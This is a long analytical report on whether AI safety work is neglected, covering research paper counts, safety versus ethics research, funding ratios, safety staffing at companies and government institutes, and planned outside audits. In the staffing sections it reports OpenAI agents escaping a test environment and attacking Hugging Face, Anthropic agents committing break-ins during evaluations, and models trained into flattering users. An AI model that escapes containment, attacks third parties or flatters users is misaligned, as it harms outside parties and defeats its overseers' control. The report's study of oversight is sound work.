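Safety methods can also cause harm. Strauss and colleagues cite research showing that people who rate a model's answers sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Training on such ratings, a standard alignment method, can make a model flatter its users. Silva and Oduro list papers finding that methods for removing toxic language, detecting hate speech and aligning models harmed speakers of African American English.

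Paper counts measure attention to safety better than they measure progress. A rise in safety's share from 1.5% to 8.3% shows that many more researchers want to publish on the subject and that reviewers accept their work, but not that AI systems have become safer.

### Does safety research crowd out ethics research?

Some researchers think that safety gets too much attention. Their main objection, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that concern about disasters that may never happen draws limited money, talent and attention away from discrimination and other harms that people already suffer.

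Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety research neglects racism against Black people. In 2025, safety papers overtook ethics papers at the ten conferences they studied, 1,282 to 1,213. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the study's 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. More than half of the 254 papers that focused on race appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all papers in the study.

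They argue that whether a harm is called a catastrophe or a mere bias depends on who gets hurt, not on how severe the harm is. They think companies draw the same line in their policies. Most frontier developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. The exceptions they found were NVIDIA and Cohere.

Some of the separation follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions, which put most research on social bias under ethics. They acknowledge this, so they also checked the wording of abstracts regardless of category. Only three of the 254 papers on race described the harm in the vocabulary of safety. This is good evidence that researchers in the two fields describe harm differently, but it doesn't show that either field takes resources from the other.

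The paper counts give only limited support to the idea that safety research is crowding out ethics research. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. However, their share fell to 4.2% at the seven conferences that aren't devoted to ethics. Ethics research might have grown faster if safety hadn't become so popular, but nobody can observe that directly.

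The distraction argument also depends on safety research being mainly about future catastrophes. Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, compared with 4,226 on ethics. Most of the growth in safety research came from papers on how models work and how to stop users from bypassing their safeguards. The argument is therefore more plausible for policy and public debate, where catastrophic risk is much more prominent than at conferences.

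Others defend the priority itself. Silva and Oduro quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that bias and discrimination are a less serious threat than machines becoming much smarter than people and replacing them. They answer that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it, and that racism has already had catastrophic effects. The disagreement is partly about how likely a future disaster is and partly about how to weigh it against harm that is certainly happening, and counting papers can't settle either question.

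One criticism of ethics research, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that recommendations such as "inclusivity" can be too vague for an engineer to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller think safety and ethics research complement each other, since both study how to understand opaque systems and how people can supervise them.

The study found few links between safety and ethics research, however. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same field. This figure seems to exclude anyone whose papers contained keywords from both fields, because it follows exactly from the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if those researchers are left out. They made up 51% of the network, so the 83% figure probably overstates the divide.

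### Which readings would point to neglect

The tracker shows that safety's share of published AI research has risen every year since 2021. Under the growth test, a falling share at the same conferences, using the same definition, would suggest neglect. The increase therefore counts against neglect of safety research in general, even if part of it comes from researchers switching to language models.

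Under the share test, neither ETO's 3% nor the tracker's 8.3% is evidence of neglect unless someone can justify a higher target. The subject breakdown gives a stronger reason for concern. The counts of nine papers on control and three on biological risk would be evidence of neglect if preprints, company reports and government testing also contained little work on these subjects. If the missing work exists but is unpublished, the low counts mainly reflect secrecy, and only the researchers' employers can say how many people are doing it.

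## Corporate AI investment compared with spending on safety

In 2025, investors put $285.9 billion into private AI companies in the United States, while the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave about $566 million, or $1 for every $505 invested. However, much of the investment never reaches researchers, and the philanthropic total leaves out the safety work that AI companies fund themselves. Other reasonable comparisons give ratios from about 20 to 1 to about 1,000 to 1.

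### Four sums called "AI investment"

Private investment is money that venture capital funds and other backers put into companies not traded on a stock exchange. Stanford HAI puts it at $285.9 billion in the US and $344.7 billion worldwide. Its broadest total, $581.7 billion, also includes public offerings, minority stakes, and $214 billion of mergers and acquisitions. When one company buys another, the money goes to the acquired company's shareholders, who may never spend it on AI.

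Companies don't necessarily spend what they raise, either. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, which for AI means mainly chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned capital expenditure of four technology companies for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Together they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Some of this spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon's total also covers its warehouses.

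Developers' research budgets are harder to find, but Anthropic's prospectus gives an upper limit for one of them. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Mint reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion of this on computing and infrastructure, compared with $7.3 billion in all of 2025. Some of that computing power is used to answer customers' requests, so the research budget must have been well under $17 billion.

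Researchers' pay is the least documented of these sums. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300 in September 2026. If each employee costs $500,000 to $1 million a year, which is a guess, Anthropic spends $2.7 billion to $5.3 billion a year on staff, many of whom aren't researchers.

Adding the four sums would count some of the same money several times. For example, money that Anthropic raises counts as private investment. It counts again as a cost when Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, and again as capital expenditure if Amazon then spends it on a data centre. A *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes puts Anthropic's contracts with Amazon's cloud business at $110 billion.

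### Who pays for safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has estimates for 13 philanthropic funders. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Funder's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Guess, based on $130m of grants in preparation |
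| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Funder's upper limit |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100m | Funder's target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Funder's forecast |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Guess |
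| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mixed |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

The 2026 total is mostly forecasts and guesses, which change quickly. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from summer 2026, listed Longview at $350 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $30 million. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own.

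Several figures also cover more than AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes defences against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic's limit covers all its causes, including animal welfare.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports the funder's own commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). The funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

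Outsiders can check only part of this. The two public grant lists that Manifund used show about $287 million for 2026 so far. They omit at least three large grants that Coefficient Giving has announced:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving
- more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab
- $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety

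Including these brings the traceable total to about $527 million.

Also, not all the money committed in 2026 can be spent that year. Redwood's grant covers two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years, and Kairos, which supports university safety groups and other fieldbuilding, will receive $50 million over two. Together, the three grants total $188 million, or about $83 million a year. The category is also broad enough to include Epoch's grant, though measuring AI progress falls outside many definitions of safety research.

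Nonprofits' budgets add little to the total because most of their money comes from the same funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research nonprofit's main supporters.

Government spending would add more, but the available figures cover only individual programmes. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million, some of it from companies and philanthropists. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering each university team about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control. Neither figure includes the running costs of government testing bodies.

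Any estimate of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams is a guess. McAleese counted 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. If each costs $1 million a year, the total is $90 million a year, or $180 million if he missed half of them. These figures exclude the computing power the staff use.

Companies also pledged support to outside researchers in 2026. Manifund reports that Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, pledged $5 million. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million of philanthropic money over three to seven years, or possibly as little as €7 million a year.

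### The ratio under different pairings

| AI spending | Safety spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All corporate investment worldwide, 2025: $582bn | Philanthropy, 2025: $566m | 1,030 to 1 |
| US private investment, 2025: $286bn | Philanthropy, 2025: $566m | 505 to 1 |
| Capital expenditure of four companies, January–September 2026: $515bn | Grants traceable by 1 November 2026: $606m | 850 to 1 |
| Planned capital expenditure of four companies, 2026: $730bn | Expected philanthropy, 2026: $1.85bn | 394 to 1 |
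| Anthropic's running costs at the rate of early 2026: $34bn a year | Expected philanthropy, 2026: $1.85bn | 18 to 1 |
| Pay of 10,000 capabilities researchers (assumed): $10bn | Pay of 594 technical safety researchers (assumed): $178m | 56 to 1 |

Traceable grants total $606 million, with $527 million from Coefficient Giving and $79 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, BlueDot and Manifund combined. The ratio of 18 to 1 is too low for the whole industry because it covers only one developer but counts philanthropic funding for the entire safety field. Adding $200 million of company and government money to the expected philanthropy would lower the ratio of 394 to 1 to about 356 to 1.

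Some people also claim that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. The claim's origin is unclear, and the figures don't support it. At that ratio, US private investment in 2025 would imply $29 million of safety funding, less than FAR.AI alone secured that year. Even the $730 billion of planned capital expenditure would imply $73 million, about a fifth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. Counting only a tiny specialism as safety could still produce a ratio of 10,000 to 1.

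A more careful estimate compares $100 billion of AI spending with $250 million to $400 million of safety spending, a ratio of between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1. This was roughly right for 2024. Stanford HAI's figures imply US private investment of about $110 billion that year. Four funders (Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund) gave about $245 million to safety between them, and company and government spending could plausibly bring the total to $400 million.

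### Why pay is a better comparison than chips

Capital expenditure is a poor guide to whether safety has enough staff, because buying chips doesn't add researchers. Between January and October 2026, the four companies raised their spending plans from about $640 billion to about $730 billion. The ratio of planned spending to the same $1.85 billion of philanthropy therefore rises from 346 to 394, even if no researcher changes jobs. The ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

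The two kinds of work also need different equipment. Someone who red-teams a finished model doesn't pay for training it, and a policy researcher hardly needs chips. Some safety research does need a lot of computing power, but it is better to measure that directly than to infer it from the price of data centres.

Pay is a better comparison because it buys working time. Suppose, as in the earlier invented headcount example, that 10,000 people outside China advance the state of the art, and that each costs $1 million a year. McAleese's 594 technical safety researchers outside China might cost $300,000 each, the midpoint of the salaries the Survival and Flourishing Fund's staff organisation is offering engineers. There would then be 17 times as many capabilities researchers, each costing 3.3 times as much, so their payroll would be 56 times as large.

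If companies then doubled the pay of capabilities researchers, the payroll ratio would rise to 112 to 1 even if they hired no one. Payroll is therefore most useful alongside a headcount. The difference in pay also matters because safety organisations may be unable to attract experienced people from companies that pay several times as much. For this reason, Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries.

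### Is money or people the limit?

Large funders now mostly describe a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving writes that promising projects outnumber the people available to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post by one of its grantmakers, claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but depend on very few advisers to find and check projects. The post argues that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and that if Coefficient Giving hires one fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

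Both posts are partly recruitment appeals, so the claim is worth checking against other evidence. Dividing the $566 million of philanthropy in 2025 by McAleese's 1,100 full-time equivalents gives about $515,000 per person. At that rate, the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 would support about 3,600 people, but the field is unlikely to have more than tripled in a year. Multi-year grants, larger computing budgets and higher salaries can absorb some of the difference, but money seems to be growing faster than staff.

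Funders' staffing also supports the claim. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named only three people on the programme that Manifund expects will give out $250 million. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June. Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners from its three 2026 calls for AI safety proposals, although decisions on two were due in the summer.

However, many applicants are short of money. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, who has sometimes helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He asked why a funder with so much money hadn't filled funding gaps like these, when SFF's part-time evaluators could allocate millions after a month or two of work.

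The grantmaker replied that an organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want donors other than Coefficient Giving. It may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet the funder's standard. It may have thought of new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to assess its application. Only the last two clearly result from a shortage of grantmakers. The grantmaker added that new staff would spend much of their time working out which organisations are missing and finding people to found them, which takes far longer than choosing among applications.

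Small projects provide the clearest evidence that good applications go unfunded. Manifund reports that in a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but only 33 received money. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 64% of the endorsed projects got nothing from the round. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding the other 58 would have cost less than $2 million, or about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving committed in August. Some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere, and a reviewer's endorsement doesn't prove that a project is worth funding.

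Small grants are becoming easier to get, though. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by November 2026, largely filling the gap left by the Long-Term Future Fund. That fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million, so for at least some funders the original budget wasn't a firm limit.

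Much more money may follow. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually. The company has issued another 847 million shares to a public benefit subsidiary, worth about $63 billion at the assumed listing price of $74. The share that will go to AI safety is unknown, but even 5% of the subsidiary's holding would exceed all the AI safety philanthropy expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving is expanding organisations now partly so that they can use such money well when it arrives.

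The evidence points to a shortage of people to start organisations, lead research and assess grants, and a smaller shortage of money for projects that large funders reject or haven't reached. To an applicant, a funder with too few staff looks the same as one with too little money, but the remedies differ because another donation to an understaffed funder may only add to its unspent money.

### Which spending figures would point to neglect

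By the growth test, the 2025 funding figures suggest that safety work was neglected. The four funders with figures for 2024 increased their giving by about 83%, to $447 million, while private investment in AI rose 127.5% worldwide, according to Stanford HAI. In 2026 the same four funders, counting the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, expect to give nearly three times as much as in 2025, while the four technology companies' capital expenditure in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. If the forecasts hold, safety funding is growing faster than that expenditure, and faster than private AI investment grew in 2025.

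On the share test, a ratio of 500 to 1 would be a bad basis for a target, because most of the larger sum doesn't pay for research. On the marginal test, if a high proportion of good projects went unfunded, that would suggest that donors neglect safety work. The grantmaking.ai round is small-scale evidence of this. If large sums were unspent for lack of grantmakers and founders, an extra person with the right skills would be worth more than an extra dollar.

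## Safety and preparedness staff in companies and public bodies

Skilled people seem to be scarcer than money, so the adequacy test depends mainly on staff. The tasks are fairly easy to list, but it is much harder to count the people doing them because frontier developers almost never publish the size of their safety teams. Most of what outsiders know about these teams comes from reorganisations, departures and accidents.

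### Six tasks and the people who do them

| Task | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing dangerous capabilities | Finding out whether a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Developers' own testers, government institutes, outside organisations such as METR |
| Threat modelling | Working out who might cause harm with a model, and how | Developers' specialists in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
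| Security | Keeping intruders out, and keeping models under test inside their test environment | Security engineers, and outsiders who report flaws for a reward |
| Monitoring | Checking what agents do once people are using them | Automated monitors, and staff who follow up their alerts |
| Incident response | Restricting or withdrawing a model, then finding out what went wrong | On-call staff from research, engineering, safety, legal and communications |
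| Outside audit | Checking whether a developer's claims about safety are true | Independent organisations such as Apollo Research and METR |

Testing needs more staff as the number of models grows, while incident response needs a minimum number of people even at a company with one product. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays. An on-call rota needs fewer people because they can sleep when there is no incident.

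The number of people needed to monitor AI agents depends mainly on how many alerts they have to read. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and an automated monitor flags one in 10,000, staff have 100 alerts to check. At half an hour each, that takes about six people working eight-hour days. A monitor that raised half as many false alarms could save the work of several people. The ratio of monitoring staff to agents is therefore a poor measure of whether monitoring is adequate, and the share of alerts left unchecked would be a much better one.

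### What companies disclose about their teams

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the most direct attempt to get team sizes from companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine AI companies and asked seven outside experts to grade them. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. In one question, it asked companies to name any teams working mainly on technical safety research and give the approximate number of full-time equivalent staff (FTEs) on each, counting each person once, under their main team.

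| Company | Overall grade | Safety teams named in the survey | Technical safety FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | Not given |
| OpenAI | C | Eight subteams and projects, including Preparedness | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | C | No answer shown | Not given |
| Meta | D+ | Preparedness, red-teaming and alignment; AI security | Not given |
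| Z.ai | D- | Safety Center | "10+" |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Did not reply | – |
| xAI | F | Did not reply | – |
| DeepSeek | F | Did not reply | – |
| Mistral | F | Did not reply | – |

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. Its team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round a model's safeguards, and not on longer-term research.

OpenAI's answer gives no numbers, but it is some help in judging McAleese's guess that the company had 15 technical safety staff in 2025. Fifteen people spread over eight subteams and projects would be fewer than two each. Some of the eight probably share staff, and the company may have hired since 2025, but 15 now looks too low.

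A company might withhold the size of its safety team out of embarrassment or because competitors could learn something from it, so a missing number doesn't show that the team is small. The institute accepts that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, since companies control what they disclose. Its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and recommended that the company build one. Their worry is reasonable, but xAI, which had answered the previous survey, was one of the four companies that didn't answer this one.

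The grades can't substitute for a headcount either, because none of the 37 indicators behind them measures staffing. The closest indicator, on technical safety research, tracks what companies publish.

The survey also asked about emergency response. Z.ai said it had all five listed measures, including a live drill in the past year, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour line to government agencies. OpenAI described formal plans and on-call rotations, and said it had used its ability to withdraw a model in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Anthropic mostly supplied links to its policies.

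The company that claimed the most complete emergency response also reported a safety team of about ten. Keeping one person on shift at all times would take half of that team if no one else helped. More likely, other departments contribute or the people on the roster are on call at home. The institute can't verify any company's answers, so a company's claim to have this capability is weak evidence that the staff exist.

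The institute isn't a neutral observer. It says it publishes the index partly to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open models, because those companies' customers add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the survey answers, which the institute printed in the companies' own words.

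### OpenAI's reorganisations

The best-documented changes to safety staff are at OpenAI. In late 2023 the company divided the work between two groups. Safety Systems dealt with misuse of existing models and products, while Superalignment worked on the safety of future models far more capable than people. OpenAI had pledged a share of its computing power to Superalignment, but it dissolved the group in 2024.

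That September OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. In February 2026 it disbanded that team too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

*OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) presents the closures of the Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams as part of a continuing reorganisation of safety work. The teams weren't very similar, though, since Superalignment did technical research and Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's mission. A count based on team names would record a loss of seven safety staff in February 2026, even if none of the seven had ever tested a model and all of them went on to do so in their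 new jobs.

The Preparedness team matters more here, because its job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. Its head, Aleksander Madry, moved to a job on AI reasoning in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported in late December that OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness, at a salary of $550,000. That was about a year or more after Madry's move, although somebody else may have run the team in between.

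OpenAI filled the post within weeks, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes him as saying there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it". The hire moved him from one AI company to another and added no one to the field. At that salary, money was probably not the obstacle, and recruiting from a direct competitor suggests a shortage of experienced candidates.

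Five months later OpenAI reorganised again, placing its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain became interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

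The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later. The company said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its story.

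The two accounts agree about who does the work but disagree about whether several specialists in different groups still make up a team. Nobody seems to have lost a job, so the number of preparedness staff may not have changed, and a headcount would not show what did change.

Responsibility for problems that cross subjects may have changed. Constantin's main criticism is that no single team now has the whole picture. For instance, an agent that breaks out of a cybersecurity test raises questions for cyber specialists, the people who build test environments and those who study whether models follow instructions. But specialists who sit with the researchers training a model may spot problems earlier, so the arrangement could work well or badly with the same people.

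Doubling the size of a safety team won't necessarily make a release safer if managers can set aside the team's findings. OpenAI, for example, has a Safety Advisory Group that can review decisions about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers recommended removing the company leadership's power to override the group.

### Departures

David Robinson, who helped develop OpenAI's system cards, left later in 2026. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* says he had led the Safety Systems team since 2024. That conflicts with Stan's account, in which Heidecke led the team from 2024 until July 2026. Robinson may have led a group within Safety Systems. Someone counting headlines about OpenAI losing its "head of safety" could easily count one post twice.

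Mint also lists ten other senior people who left that year. Three worked on safety or something close to it: Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. The rest include the chief operating officer, the chief marketing officer and the head of robotics. The list can't show whether safety staff leave more often than others, because it doesn't give the number of senior people in each kind of job. It also leaves out everyone who joined.

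People's reasons for leaving are more informative than the number who leave. Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he left OpenAI. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, he blamed the company's culture and unsafe approaches to development. He argued that researchers need new scientific results before anyone builds systems far more capable than today's. A month before he left, he wrote that OpenAI was changing quickly but that he did not know "whether we are changing fast enough". He was concerned about speed and missing knowledge, which a larger team would not necessarily fix.

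Kommersant also reports that OpenAI had earlier dismissed three employees, accusing them of giving confidential information to an AI safety organisation. Whether or not the accusation was true, dismissals reduce the number of staff without showing that the company wanted fewer people.

### Did the 2026 incidents happen because of too few staff?

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's agents committed break-ins during evaluations the company had misconfigured. Both companies later paused some of their training.

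The explanations so far don't mention a lack of people.

| Who | Explanation | Main fault implied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI representative, September 2026, as reported by Kommersant | Too few measures for detecting misalignment, and models that improved faster than expected | Process and haste |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models | Process |
| California's attorney general | A culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety | Haste |
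| Robinson, on the company in general | Company culture and gaps in the science | Haste and missing knowledge |

All four have some reason to favour their own version. A company looks better saying that its models improved faster than expected than admitting that it hired too few people to monitor them. The attorney general's claim comes from a lawsuit and has not yet been tested in court. The lawsuit alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

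People can also describe the same shortage of staff time as haste or understaffing, depending on whether they want slower development or a larger team. If the safety checks for each new model take a team ten weeks, and the company produces a new model every eight weeks, the team falls further behind with every model. The company can fix this by hiring 25% more people for the team or by waiting ten weeks between models.

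A pause therefore relieves a staff shortage without hiring, but only if the amount of checking stays the same. The amount of checking at OpenAI has grown. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping frontier training runs off the live internet and monitoring every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its staff now write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

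If the new checks took 15 weeks instead of ten, and models came every 12 weeks instead of every eight, the team would be as overstretched as before. OpenAI has not published either figure. Some of the new work also needs fewer people than it seems to, because OpenAI uses its own strongest models to look for weaknesses in its test environments.

One of OpenAI's survey answers, given before the Hugging Face attack, is clearer evidence of a problem with process. OpenAI said that outside organisations tested its model after the company had made it widely available to its own staff. Earlier testing might not have prevented the attack, which happened during an evaluation, but the delay was a choice and not the result of unfilled posts.

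Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations are harder to classify. A wrong setting is first of all a process failure, and an automatic check might catch it more reliably than another tired engineer. It is evidence of understaffing if the company required a second person to review each setup and people skipped the review because nobody was free.

Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which is better evidence about staffing than anything either company said. Those engineers number nearly four times the 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted at the company, but only about 3% of its roughly 5,300 employees. Managers don't usually take that many people off products unless they think the other work is understaffed.

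It also suggests that part of the shortage is easy to fix, because Anthropic could fill these jobs with engineers it already had. It probably couldn't do that for research on how to supervise systems more capable than people. However, reliability includes keeping a service running, and privacy falls outside the narrow definition of safety. Counting all 150 as new safety staff would make the company's safety workforce appear to grow from 40 to 190 without any new hires.

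### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models, often before release. The EU AI Office oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI. Because these bodies do different work, a larger staff at one doesn't mean it is better staffed than the others.

McAleese's 2025 count gave the UK institute 50 technical safety staff, more than any single company in his table. The institute probably came out ahead because a government body lists its purpose openly, while companies hide their team sizes. If the true figure at OpenAI or Google DeepMind is several times his guess, the institute has fewer technical safety staff than a company whose work it checks.

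Stanford HAI reports that government-backed institutes have spread to more countries. This doesn't show that governments have more testers in total, because ten new institutes with four staff each would together have fewer people than the UK institute alone. Small institutes may also struggle with tasks that need a minimum number of staff. Few new AI PhDs enter government, so governments have to hire most testers from companies, universities or nonprofits.

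Published reports are a poor guide to what these institutes do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside testers prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave the British and American institutes as examples. An institute that seems to publish very little could therefore still have a full workload.

Budgets are also a misleading measure of staff numbers. The UK institute's Alignment Project, for example, funds outside researchers and none of the institute's own staff. Computing power can also take up a large part of a testing budget.

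Vacancies are the most useful staffing figure for a public body, because governments usually approve a fixed number of posts. Suppose one institute has filled 70 of its 100 approved posts, and another has filled all 70 of its posts. Both have 70 staff, but the first has money for more and can't find them, perhaps because companies pay several times as much. It needs to raise pay or hire faster, since funding more posts would only add to its vacancies. The second may need more money, or may already have enough people.

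### How many auditors would it take?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
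- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. That is a big change from ordinary pre-release testing. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator was more than two weeks but at most three.

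Six people working for four months is two person-years. This gives a rough way to estimate how many auditors the promises would require, assuming every assessment is about as large as Apollo's and each company has four teams.

| Scenario | Auditors needed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's first phase, once | 8 person-years |
| Permanent teams at OpenAI and Anthropic | 48 people |
| Permanent teams at all nine companies in the index | 216 people |
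| One extra audit a year at each of the nine, of two person-years | 18 more people |

Apollo's team is the only one whose size is known, so the table shows only orders of magnitude. METR's two assessments might take more people and Goodfire's fewer.

The last row stands in for audits under state law. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both add to the demand for auditors, but how much depends on which companies need an audit and how thorough it has to be. If the auditor mainly reads documents and interviews a few people, an audit might take one person two months, so nine audits would take 1.5 person-years. If the auditor has to repeat the company's tests, two person-years could be too low.

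McAleese counted about 600 technical safety FTEs worldwide. Permanent teams at two companies would take up 8% of them, which seems manageable. Teams at all nine plus the yearly audits would take up 39%, and most of the 600 aren't auditors. Demand could therefore exceed supply if other developers copied the scheme or governments required it.

Auditors also come from the same small pool as everyone else in the field. If Apollo moves six experienced people from its own research to auditing, or a developer's testers leave to become auditors, the number of audits rises but some other safety work stops. More money would help somewhat, but training an evaluator takes time, and an auditor who has just left a company may not be independent enough to audit it.

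Critics think evaluators' limited access is a bigger problem with OpenAI's first phase than its size. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms give them less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Her comments appeared in an NPR story that HeadTopics republished as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

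Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. They can publish what they learn in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

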